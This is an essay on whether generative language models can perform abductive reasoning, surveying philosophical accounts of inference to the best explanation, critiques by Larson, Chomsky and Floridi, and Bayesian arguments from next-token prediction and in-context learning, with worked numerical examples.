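# Whether generative models can infer the best explanation, and whether gradient descent finds good solutions

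## What abduction is, and what training a generative model does

Abduction is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. A doctor reasons this way when inferring a disease from symptoms, as did the two astronomers who, in the 1840s, inferred a still unidentified eighth planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A generative model learns to assign probabilities to data such as text and to produce new samples like it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model can perform abduction. Critics hold that a system built to reproduce the distribution of its data can only imitate explanations that people have already written. Their opponents reply that predicting the data well enough requires inferring what produced it. They assume that gradient descent, the training procedure that changes the model's billions of numbers a little at a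 time, ends at a good setting of those numbers and not at one of the far more numerous bad ones.

In the standard example of abduction, someone comes home, finds the lawn wet and concludes that it rained. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish abduction from deduction and induction. Deduction starts from the cause. If rain always wets the lawn and it rained, the lawn must be wet. Induction generalises from many wet lawns to a rule, for instance that wet grass in the morning usually means rain in the night. Abduction starts from this one wet lawn and infers an event nobody saw. The conclusion can be false even when the reasoning is sensible, because a sprinkler would also have wetted the grass.

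New information can also overturn an abductive conclusion. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* gives a version of the example in which the street is dry, so a sprinkler explains the wet grass better than rain does. Logicians call such inference non-monotonic, because an added premise can take a conclusion away, and ampliative, because the conclusion goes beyond the premises. Induction also has both properties, as Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) note in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, so neither property distinguishes abduction from induction.

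Igor Douven distinguishes induction from abduction differently in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). An inductive inference appeals only to observed frequencies. For example, if 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, we can infer that Louise speaks both. An abductive inference appeals to what would explain the observations, though it may also use frequencies. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, can infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain those observations. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, the main thesis of Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper was the stronger claim that every warranted generalisation from observed cases is an inference of this explanatory kind. On either view, a system's use of statistics does not by itself settle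 whether it performs abduction.

### Generating explanations and choosing among them

The term "abduction" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who gave it this schema: we observe a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be "a matter of course"; so there is reason to suspect A. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, shows that the schema can support two contradictory theories. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. This is a matter of course if burning means combining with oxygen. It is equally a matter of course if burning objects release a substance, phlogiston, into the surrounding air, because a vacuum has no air to receive it. Partly for this reason, most scholars read Peirce as describing how people come up with hypotheses, not how they decide which to believe. However, Kapitan, in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), takes Peirce's abduction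 to include a first selection of hypotheses for further scrutiny.

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the schema is incomplete even as an account of invention. The hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. According to Douven's *Peirce on Abduction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt also considered whether abduction could be a filter that decides which conjectures deserve a test, but rejected this because infinitely many hypotheses would pass. Douven finds that too quick, since only a handful of them might explain the fact satisfactorily. Either way, the schema doesn't explain how someone first thinks of A.

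Harman was interested in the other half of the problem, inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a hypothesis as true because it would explain the evidence better than any competing hypothesis would. By his criteria, a better hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc (less obviously made up to fit the fact in hand), and it explains more. If the lawn and the street are both wet, rain explains both with a single event, while the sprinkler explains only the lawn and a second event, such as a passing road-sweeper, is needed to explain the street. Harman declined to analyse the criteria further, and philosophers still dispute what simplicity is and how to weigh it against how much a hypothesis explains. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people sometimes grossly overestimate the probability of the simpler explanation. Dellsén regards inference to the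 best explanation as a way of approximating reasoning with probabilities.

Peter Lipton combined the generation and selection of hypotheses in a single account in 1991. A reasoner first generates a limited set of competing hypotheses and then infers the best of them, guided by explanatory considerations at both stages. Abduction in the broad sense covers both. Salimi and colleagues adopt this picture for language models, calling the stages hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection, because researchers had been using "abduction" for very different tasks. Some asked models to write an explanation from scratch, while others asked them to pick one of two. Given this difference, it is unsurprising that a 2023 survey rated abduction the easiest of the three kinds of reasoning for language models, while a 2025 assessment found that models struggled with it and did well at deduction.

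### The best of a bad lot

Choosing the best candidate explanation doesn't help if the right one is not among the candidates. Bas van Fraassen made this objection in 1989, and *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* (Iranzo, 2001) quotes the passage. Scientists can compare a theory only with rivals that somebody has already thought of, so the winner may be merely "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is probably true, they must also believe that the truth is more likely than not to be among the theories they compared, and the comparison doesn't support that belief. For example, a householder who finds a wet lawn and has never heard of burst water pipes can weigh rain against sprinklers perfectly and still be wrong if a pipe has burst.

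Adding "none of the above" would complete the list, but that hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so it will rank low as an explanation even when it is true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, gives the example of a ransacked house. "Nobody broke in" explains neither the broken lock nor the missing valuables, and any story that did explain them would automatically rank above it. Stathis Psillos has argued instead that background knowledge keeps poor candidates off a scientist's list. Iranzo replies that earlier scientists selected that background knowledge from earlier lists, so the same question arises about those lists.

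Other philosophers change the rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton require the best candidate to also be a good enough explanation, and Theo Kuipers concludes only that it is closer to the truth than its rivals. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the inference. That may well be right about the rule, but reformulating it cannot supply a missing candidate. A machine could fail at abduction by never producing the right hypothesis, or by producing it but ranking it too low. A test that provides the candidates can detect only the second failure.

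### What pretraining minimises

A language model begins with pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a large body of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are typically a little shorter than words. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and the training text at 1 to 20 trillion. At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is a single number that measures how badly it does:

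L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and xₜ₊₁ is the token that came next. The sum runs over all positions in the text. With natural logarithms, a position adds 0 to the loss if the model gave the true next token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01.

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose the words "The lawn is wet because" occur 100 times, followed by "it" in 70 cases and "the" in 30. If the model gives "it" a probability of q and "the" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss after those words is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. Its minimum is 0.611, at q = 0.7. At q = 1 the loss would be infinite, because the model would give "the" a probability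 of zero.

The general statement splits the average loss into two terms:

average loss = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model)

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot remove. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this identity to argue that pretraining promotes calibration. When a model is calibrated, events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

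But "the data" can mean either the training text itself or the wider distribution of language from which that text is a sample. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the target is how often each token followed each string in the training text. Most long strings occur there only once, and for those the target gives all its probability to the one token that followed. A model that matched this target perfectly would in effect have memorized the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model which merely regurgitates random documents from an error-free training set makes no errors but fails to estimate the wider distribution. They add that matching that distribution exactly would be optimal but would take a prohibitive amount of data.

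Their paper also shows that a model can match its training data well and still state falsehoods. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model has no explanation from which to work them out. On these facts, a pretrained model should state falsehoods at a rate at least equal to the share of them that occur only once in training. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20 per cent of them wrong.

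### Gradient descent and the loss landscape

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the update moves every parameter a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a random batch of text instead of the whole corpus, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most large models use a refinement such as AdamW, which rescales the steps with running averages of past gradients. For a single prediction, a step raises the probability of the token that came next. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes explicit that the other tokens lose probability only because the total must stay at 1.

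A toy model with two parameters shows the geometry of gradient descent. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it should return 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is the squared error, (ab − 1)². At a = b = 0.5, the output is 0.25 and the loss is 0.5625. The loss has a slope of −0.75 in each parameter, so one step with η = 0.1 raises both to 0.575 and lowers the loss to about 0.448. Further steps bring ab close to 1.

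The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss as a height above every possible pair (a, b). For a real model, it has billions of dimensions. A global minimum is a point with no other point below it. The toy model has infinitely many, since 1 × 1 and 2 × 0.5 do equally well. At a = b = 0, both slopes are zero, but raising both parameters together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. This is called a saddle point, and the surface around it is shaped like a mountain pass. Gradient descent would never move if it started exactly there, and it would leave slowly if it started nearby, because the slopes there are small.

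A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves. It is called bad or spurious if some distant setting has a lower loss, as when it is the floor of the shallower of two valleys. The toy landscape has no bad local minima. In a landscape that has them, plain gradient descent can get stuck in one permanently, because it follows only the slope at its current setting.

It is easier to show that a language model has good parameter settings than to show that training finds them. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, prove that a sufficiently expressive model has some parameter setting that brings the divergence from the data below any chosen bound. The theorem gives no reason to think that gradient descent finds such a setting.

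### Post-training

Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training then changes the model's parameters and often its objective. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to selected examples. Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, so the model is no longer trained only to match the distribution of the data. For this reason, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibrated answers from base models but finds no reason to expect them after reinforcement learning, though its theory does not rule them out. An argument about what a pure imitator of text can do therefore applies directly to a base model, but further argument is needed to extend it to the systems most people use.

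*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* relies on 2025 evidence that common post-training methods mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first attempt and do not fundamentally extend the model's reasoning. If so, the base model must already give good answers an appreciable probability, a property known as coverage. Next-token loss is an imperfect predictor of coverage. In one experiment in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a model had good coverage despite a large next-token loss, and picking the best of several sampled answers worked.

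### Two places for abduction, and two kinds of good optimum

Abduction could take place while a model trains or while someone uses it. In training, the observations are the whole corpus, and the hypothesis is whatever account of its origin the parameters come to embody. This fits Harman's description only loosely. Gradient descent holds one candidate at a time and doesn't compare it with rivals. Its explicit criterion is the loss, so any preference for simple or unified accounts has to come from the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Van Fraassen's worry about a bad lot also applies, with the lot now being the parameter settings that training can reach.

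When a generative model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed. The prompt contains the observation (a wet lawn, a dry street), and the answer contains the hypothesis. The model may first write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in which it lists several candidates and compares them. Floridi and colleagues describe training as gathering correlations and use as sampling from them, and find abduction in neither. However, a model might acquire an accurate internal account of how rain and sprinklers wet things during training, then fail to apply it to the question. It could also write out a careful comparison of hypotheses without having such an account. A poor answer is therefore weak evidence about what training achieved, and a good answer does not by itself show that training produced an explanation.

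"A good optimum" is ambiguous too. It can mean a parameter setting with low training loss, or one whose predictions hold up on new cases. The recording of the training text is excellent in the first sense and useless in the second, but the difference is harder to spot in less extreme examples. Suppose a model learns about lawns and streets in a month when nobody runs a sprinkler. The rules "when the lawn is wet, so is the street" and "rain wets both" fit every day of that month equally well, so they have the same training loss. Once someone runs a sprinkler, the lawn can be wet while the street is dry, and only the second rule allows for that. A proof that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of the training loss would not show which rule the model learns, but the claim that prediction leads to explanation requires it to learn the second.

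## The case that generative models only imitate explanation

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientist Erik Larson argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* that no existing approach to AI could lead to abduction. Symbolic AI uses deduction, applying hand-written rules to facts, while machine learning uses induction, finding patterns in examples. Neither accounts for someone who sees a wet street, notices that the sun is out and the pavement dry, and decides that the tanker parked down the road must have washed it. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, which introduces the book with this story, quotes Larson as saying that we guess which hypotheses are plausible "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities".

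### Can deduction and induction add up to abduction?

Larson told TechTalks that deduction, induction and abduction are formally distinct, so none reduces to another and no mixture of two yields the third. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers tried to program abduction by developing abductive logic programming, which Larson dismisses as a variant of deduction. Later they turned to Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which a program can use to work out the most probable disease given a set of symptoms. Larson counts these as induction and calls them "abduction in name only". According to The Critic's *The limits of logic* (2022), he also writes in his book that nobody "has the slightest clue" how to program genuine abduction.

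The main obstacle to automating abductive inference is judging which explanations are relevant. Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021), which praises the book, gives the example of some missing documents. People would suspect a bank official rather than the local ice cream vendor, and most would never think of the zoo keeper. Nobody knows how to turn that judgment into a rule.

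However, deduction, induction and abduction are relations between premises and a conclusion, not kinds of machinery. A program could list possible causes of a wet lawn, score each by how well it fits the evidence and print the highest-scoring one. Each step of the computation would be determined by the one before, but "it rained" would still not follow deductively from "the lawn is wet". So the formal difference doesn't imply that a machine made of deductive steps, or one that learned from examples, cannot reach abductive conclusions. A trained system may also have a skill that nobody knows how to program. For example, nobody could write adequate rules for recognising a face, but neural networks learned to do it from photographs.

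Larson argues that the inferences of systems that learn "have to be in the data, so to speak", whereas people routinely draw conclusions that no past record contains. Researchers could test this empirical claim on later models, but only if critics said what would count as abduction. A reviewer for the Independent Institute complains that the literature doesn't make clear how people use abduction, or even what the word means.

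Dembski (2023), an admirer of Larson, did run a test. In *Inferring the Best Explanation via Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that he had thought this kind of inference "forever beyond the reach of artificial intelligence". On 11 September 2023 he asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose the better of two explanations, and it did well. Colleagues objected that the model only had to weigh hypotheses Dembski had already written, which left out the hard part. The next day he gave it a story and no hypotheses. In the story, Fred, a concert pianist, is playing in his friend Joe's bar when he suddenly has to stop. Joe puts a gun to Fred's head. Fred thanks him and plays on, and the customers think nothing of it.

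ChatGPT suggested that Fred had a rare condition that made him freeze, that only a jolt of fear could release him, and that Joe and the regulars knew this. Dembski then offered the word "hiccups". ChatGPT replied that hiccups were a simpler explanation, since a fright is a folk remedy for them. Google's Bard, given the same prompts, suggested, among other things, that Joe was helping a reserved friend to express himself, and it did no better a month later.

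Dembski could no longer deny that ChatGPT can infer the best explanation, but his test is too weak to establish this. ChatGPT's own answer was close, but it recognised the correct one only after Dembski supplied it. The story also resembles an old riddle, very probably in the training text, in which a man asks a barman for water, the barman points a gun at him and the man says thank you. Still, ChatGPT's first answer already had the right structure, with a fright as the cure and everyone in on it, and it had no list of candidates to work from. A friend of Dembski's suggested that the model might be doing something roughly Bayesian over far more hypotheses than a person can survey, much as a chess program wins by examining more positions. On that view, it does infer the best explanation, but in a different way from people. The philosopher Paul Thagard has also reached the opposite conclusion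 to Larson's.

### Prediction and explanation

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, object to prediction itself as a goal. Their example is an apple dropped from the hand. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a counterfactual, such as that any such object would fall, and a cause, as in "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity." They write that machine learning describes and predicts but "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws", and they infer that its predictions will always be superficial and dubious.

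They are right that accurate prediction can come without explanation. For example, the rule that the street is wet whenever the lawn is works until someone runs a sprinkler. But they treat predicting events and predicting text as the same task. A system can predict the paths of falling apples without using any sentences about gravity, but one that predicts what people write has to predict physics textbooks, accident reports and sentences that begin "The apple would not have fallen if". A good completion of that sentence makes a counterfactual claim. The model may get it right by tracking causes or by recalling similar sentences, and we cannot tell which from a definition of explanation.

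They also cite Karl Popper's view that science seeks powerful and highly improbable theories, and complain that language models "trade merely in probabilities". This mixes two kinds of probability. Einstein's theory that mass bends space-time was improbable in Popper's sense, because it claimed so much that it could easily have been false. But a statement of the theory is a highly probable continuation of "According to Einstein, apples fall because". A preference for probable text doesn't stop a model from stating a bold theory, though it might stop the model from being the first to state one. Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* reports that Tom Zahavy takes this second view in a recent position paper.

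Chomsky and colleagues make some claims that are easy to check. They expect that a model may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as saying that John will not talk to someone or other, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. They also claim that models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Their last example is a conversation in which ChatGPT declines to say whether terraforming Mars would be moral. By their own account, its programmers had restricted what it could say on controversial topics, so the conversation is poor evidence about what prediction can achieve.

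### A stochastic core and an abductive appearance

Floridi and colleagues make a more careful case, written in December 2025, when models could do far more. They grant that models propose plausible hypotheses and often pick the one a person would, at a near-human level on some multiple-choice tests. But they hold that this only looks like inference to the best explanation, because a model is at its core stochastic, meaning it works by drawing from probabilities.

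Their main example is a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. They imagine a model's answer that mentions thickened engine oil and a weak battery, since cold makes batteries less efficient. The answer ends with the conclusion that, "based on your description", the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic who said this would be inferring the best explanation. In their view, the model strings together probable sentences about car trouble, and its conclusion reproduces a human conversational habit. They wrote the answer themselves, so it illustrates their thesis but isn't evidence for it.

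Their argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training teaches a model which tokens are likely to follow which, not which statements are true.
2. Its explanations look like explanations because people wrote the training text, and much of that text records human inferences to the best explanation.
3. The model doesn't verify its explanations.
4. It explains even when no explanation is warranted, because its task is to produce a plausible continuation.
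5. Therefore it performs no abduction, although its output looks abductive.

The paper has only one version, dated 10 December 2025, and apparently no one has published a reply. Floridi and colleagues answer five objections themselves, three of which are that they credit the models with too much. The first of these is that models infer nothing at all. They reply that abduction is only an analogy for what models do, though choosing the next word is a purely statistical inference of a kind. The second is that models have no common sense or grasp of causes. They reply that text carries enough causal knowledge for a model to mimic human causal reasoning. If asked for a possible cause of smoke, a model will answer "fire" and mean it as a cause, even though it has never seen fire or smoke. The third is that the output is often incoherent. They reply that they are discussing capable models, whose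 imitation improves with scale.

A fourth objection concerns other kinds of model. The paper limits its thesis to models that work by completing tokens, and still counts GPT-5.1 among them. Only one objection comes from people who think that models reason, who point out that models sometimes outperform humans on reasoning tasks. The paper answers that a model may have been trained on many similar examples, like a student who has seen enough worked solutions to solve a new problem in the same format.

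### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true of pretraining. Floridi and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which a model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because those words are the most likely continuation. But they are the most likely because Armstrong did walk on the Moon and people wrote about it. The loss does not measure truth, yet in cases like this one a true answer lowers it. This connection depends on the training text, and Floridi and colleagues rightly add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. An objective also does not determine how a system meets it. Natural selection favours offspring rather than true beliefs, yet it produced people who can diagnose a faulty car. Post-training that rewards verified answers weakens the premise further.

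Premise 2 is about where a skill came from. Medical students also learn the form of a diagnosis by reading other people's. To support the conclusion, the premise must add that the model copies the content too, and Floridi and colleagues do say that it "outputs typical causes for typical effects". That can be tested. Suppose that a flat battery accounts for 80 per cent of failures on cold mornings and thick oil for the other 20, and that the driver adds that the headlights are bright. Suppose also that headlights are bright in 5 per cent of the cases with a flat battery and in 90 per cent of those with thick oil. Bayes' theorem, which they present as a way to justify abductive inference with numbers, multiplies how common each cause is by how well it predicts the evidence:

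flat battery: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

thick oil: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Thick oil now has a probability of 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82 per cent. A system that repeats the typical cause will still diagnose the battery, while one that weighs the evidence will switch to thick oil. Drivers have also written about headlights, so a stricter test would describe an invented machine, state how its parts fail and ask for a diagnosis. Floridi and colleagues expect models to fail when a puzzle has a twist unlike anything in training. Part of their evidence is that GPT-3, a model from 2020, solved analogy puzzles but could fail when researchers altered them slightly.

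Premise 3 is true of a bare model if verification means checking the world, but abduction doesn't require such checks. Peirce's schema ends with a reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true, before anyone tests it. Floridi and colleagues adopt Hans Reichenbach's division of science into discovery, in which abduction supplies candidate hypotheses, and justification, in which researchers test them. They write that language models "seem to perform only the first part", which comes close to conceding that models do abduction in Peirce's sense but not justification.

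People also get much of their verification from outside themselves. The human safeguards Floridi and colleagues list include new evidence, experiments and debates. A fair comparison would pair a model without tools with a person relying on thought alone, or a scientist in a laboratory with a model that can run experiments. Floridi and colleagues rule out the second comparison by saying that a model's need for other systems "only proves the point".

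A model can also test an explanation for consistency without checking it against the world. Floridi and colleagues describe how GPT-5.1 writes hidden tokens as a scratchpad before it answers, which helps with multi-step logic and reduces errors. They are right that this is more token completion, but a person's rough working is also more writing, and it helps people catch mistakes.

Floridi and colleagues call the fault in premise 4 "over-abduction", and there is evidence for it. *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (Horgan, 2023) summarises a talk in which Larson reported that ChatGPT tended to invent causal connections between unrelated events. In Dembski's test, however, ChatGPT's answer began with a statement that Joe's motives were not clear and ended with a warning that its interpretation "makes certain leaps and assumptions". Floridi and colleagues also recommend enabling models to answer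 "I do not know", so they evidently don't think the fault is incurable. A doctor who names a disease for every patient, including the healthy ones, is still doing abduction, but doing it badly.

### Does "statistical" exclude "inference"?

If the premises don't establish the conclusion, the argument depends heavily on the word "stochastic". Floridi and colleagues describe the inside of a model as random sampling guided by probabilities, and treat this as a reason to deny that it reasons. But a description of a model as arithmetic followed by sampling can be complete at its own level and still leave open what the arithmetic accomplishes. A neurologist can describe a doctor's brain as cells that exchange ions and fire when a voltage passes a threshold, partly at random. The doctor still infers that a patient has measles, even though measles appears nowhere in that description. Cappelen and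 Dever (2025), who argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, call their opponent the "Just an X" sceptic.

Floridi and colleagues themselves supply two counterexamples. They write that a Bayesian network that finds the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms is "effectively performing IBE" (inference to the best explanation). So they, unlike Larson, accept that a calculation with probabilities can count as abduction. They also imagine a man, Jones, who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to wear a suit. His clothes look random to anyone who hasn't seen the coin and fully determined to anyone who has. Whether a system, including a language model, is stochastic can therefore depend on the level of description. A model that always picks the most likely token can give the same answer every time, but nobody would say that this consistency means it is reasoning.

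Pietsch argues that neural networks implement "variational induction", a method of inferring general relationships by varying the circumstances of a phenomenon and observing what changes. Larson could accept this, since variational induction is still induction.

The comparison with brains shows that a system can have a low-level physical description and still make inferences, but it doesn't show that models do. A thunderstorm has such a description too, and it infers nothing. Showing that a model performs abduction would require evidence of the right organisation at a higher level. In the car example, a network might have one internal state for the battery and another for the oil. Information about the headlights would push these states in opposite directions, and altering either state would change the diagnosis.

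### Mechanism, understanding and performance

"It only imitates explanation" can be a claim about performance, that a model's explanations will be bad, at least in unfamiliar cases. Good explanations of unfamiliar cases would refute this. It can also be a claim about mechanism, that the process inside the model is not an inference from evidence to hypothesis, however good the answers are. Experiments on the network are relevant to this claim. Or it can be a claim about understanding, that the model doesn't grasp what its words mean. Most critics make more than one of these claims and switch between them.

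Larson's 2021 book made claims about performance, using examples such as "the box is in the pen", where the pen must be an enclosure because a box doesn't fit inside a writing instrument. By October 2023, Horgan reports, Larson acknowledged that ChatGPT had overcome language hurdles that Larson had not expected anyone to clear soon when writing the book. Larson still thought that it lacked a model of how the world works and was probably a dead end. *After AI*, Larson's essay from about 2026, concedes that Anthropic's models later answered the hard language questions that the book had presented as notorious challenges. Larson sounds more disappointed than doubtful there. The success came from huge amounts of text and computing power, and in Larson's view it taught us nothing about how people solve problems. The publisher's description of Larson and Ng's forthcoming book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*,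 says that most leading models rely on "statistical induction at scale" and have no grasp of meaning. So Larson has given up much of the claim about performance and kept the other two.

Floridi and colleagues defend a thesis that is harder to test. They predict that the appearance of reasoning can break down in truly novel situations, which is a claim about performance. But they also expect models' explanations to become "increasingly indistinguishable" from human ones, and they attribute superhuman scores to familiar examples. If a future model included an "abduction engine", they write, this would only reinforce their point, because it would show that models need one. These replies leave almost no performance that could count against the thesis. Success on the invented machine would be an exception, because a model cannot have read about the failures of a device made up for the test.

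The claim about understanding is even harder to test. It often draws on what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how words get their meaning from contact with the things they name. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) holds that language models recombine patterns from human text to simulate understanding "without any grounding whatsoever". But it also holds that they can give useful verbal definitions to a learner who does have grounding. On this view, someone could learn a correct explanation from a system that understands nothing. *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* argues that AI can only do "zombie reasoning", because real reasoning requires an inner life. No answer from a model, right or wrong, could count for or against this claim. It may be true, but it has no bearing on whether a model can infer the right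 diagnosis from a cold engine and bright headlights.

The claim about mechanism does bear on that, because a model that only recalls familiar explanations should fail where none is available. Floridi and colleagues concede more on this point than their conclusion suggests. They note that researchers disagree about whether language models contain implicit models of the world, and allow that a model's explanations often align with a causal model "because language encodes causal information". If the causal information is in the text, training could in principle extract it, and sampling would then draw on a representation of causes. They report no experiment on a network's internals that would rule this out.

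## The case that good prediction requires inferring hidden causes

Those who think that models can explain usually argue that a model must extract causal information from text to predict well enough, not just that training could extract it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote this remark and call the intuition natural but not formal. The intuition can be stated formally using probability theory.

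### The ideal predictor

Suppose a training corpus consists of records of coin tosses. Half the records come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and nothing in a record says which coin produced it. The best forecast of the next toss is:

p(next | data) = Σₕ p(next | h) × p(h | data)

Here h stands for a hypothesis about what produced the data. The formula takes each hypothesis's forecast, multiplies it by the hypothesis's posterior probability (its probability once the data are in) and adds up the results. After three heads in a row, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior. A fair coin produces three heads with a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125, and the biased coin does so with a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729. The two coins were equally common to begin with, so:

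p(biased | three heads) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85

p(heads next | three heads) ≈ 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

After three heads, the fourth toss is heads in 84 per cent of such records, so pretraining pushes the model towards giving heads a probability of 0.84, although nobody has told it that there are two kinds of coin. If the fourth toss is tails, the probability that the coin is biased falls to 0.54.

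A system that outputs 0.84 because of this calculation has weighed two explanations of the tosses. A table that counts what followed three heads would contain the same number, but tables become impractical for longer records. After 20 tosses the table needs more than a million rows, one for each possible sequence, and after 100 tosses almost none of the possible sequences will ever have occurred. Someone who uses the two hypotheses needs only the number of heads and tails. Long passages of text are also nearly always new, so a model that predicts them well must use something more compact than a table, and an account of what produced the text is an obvious candidate. Inferring hidden causes is therefore an efficient way to predict, but this doesn't prove that it is the only one.

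### Learning a task from a prompt

In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat this as the coin calculation on a larger scale. Documents tend to stick to one subject and format, such as a short biography where a nationality usually follows a name, so a model that predicts them well must infer what they call the document's concept. The model can then infer a prompt's concept in the same way, using each example as further evidence.

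Unlike ordinary documents, prompts string together unrelated examples. "Mahatma Gandhi" would hardly ever follow "German" in a biography, so the jumps between examples are misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that in-context learning still works if each example gives more information about the right concept than the jumps obscure. As examples accumulate, the weight on every other concept shrinks exponentially, and the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those that generated the training data.

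To test the theory, they trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated by five hidden Markov models, one for each concept. A hidden Markov model moves at random among states that an observer can't see and emits a visible token at each move. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 16-layer transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) predicted the right token 85 per cent of the time. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96 per cent. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or had random transitions.

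It also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the training text. The networks could choose well among the hypotheses they had but could not add a new one, which is van Fraassen's bad lot problem. They may have failed to learn anything more general because they were trained on only five concepts. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers imitated the Bayesian predictor and also handled classes of functions absent from their pretraining. It also reports an upper bound of log(N)/τ on the error of an ideal predictor, where N is the number of possible sources and τ is the length of the prompt. Going from a thousand sources to a million only doubles this bound, so having many hypotheses is not in itself an obstacle.

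Researchers disagree about whether full-sized language models are Bayesian in this sense. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites one analysis that finds their in-context learning consistent with Bayesian learning and another, from 2024, that finds it is not. The second analysis tests the martingale property. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. After three heads, for example, the ideal coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.84. A fourth head would raise the forecast to 0.865 and a tail would lower it to 0.715, and the weighted average of these is 0.84. The language models violated this rule. Order also affects their predictions when it shouldn't. Rearranging the same four examples changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' small transformer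 by 10 to 40 per cent, and GPT-3 shows a similar sensitivity. These results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but a system that weighs hypotheses approximately could produce them.

### Beliefs inside a network

Correct predictions don't show how a network makes them, so Shai and colleagues looked at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They started from the fact that even someone who knows exactly how a process works must still infer what state it is in. One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and then starts again. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that the second 1 was the random digit and that a 0 must come next.

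In general, let η list the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and let Tₓ hold the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is:

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

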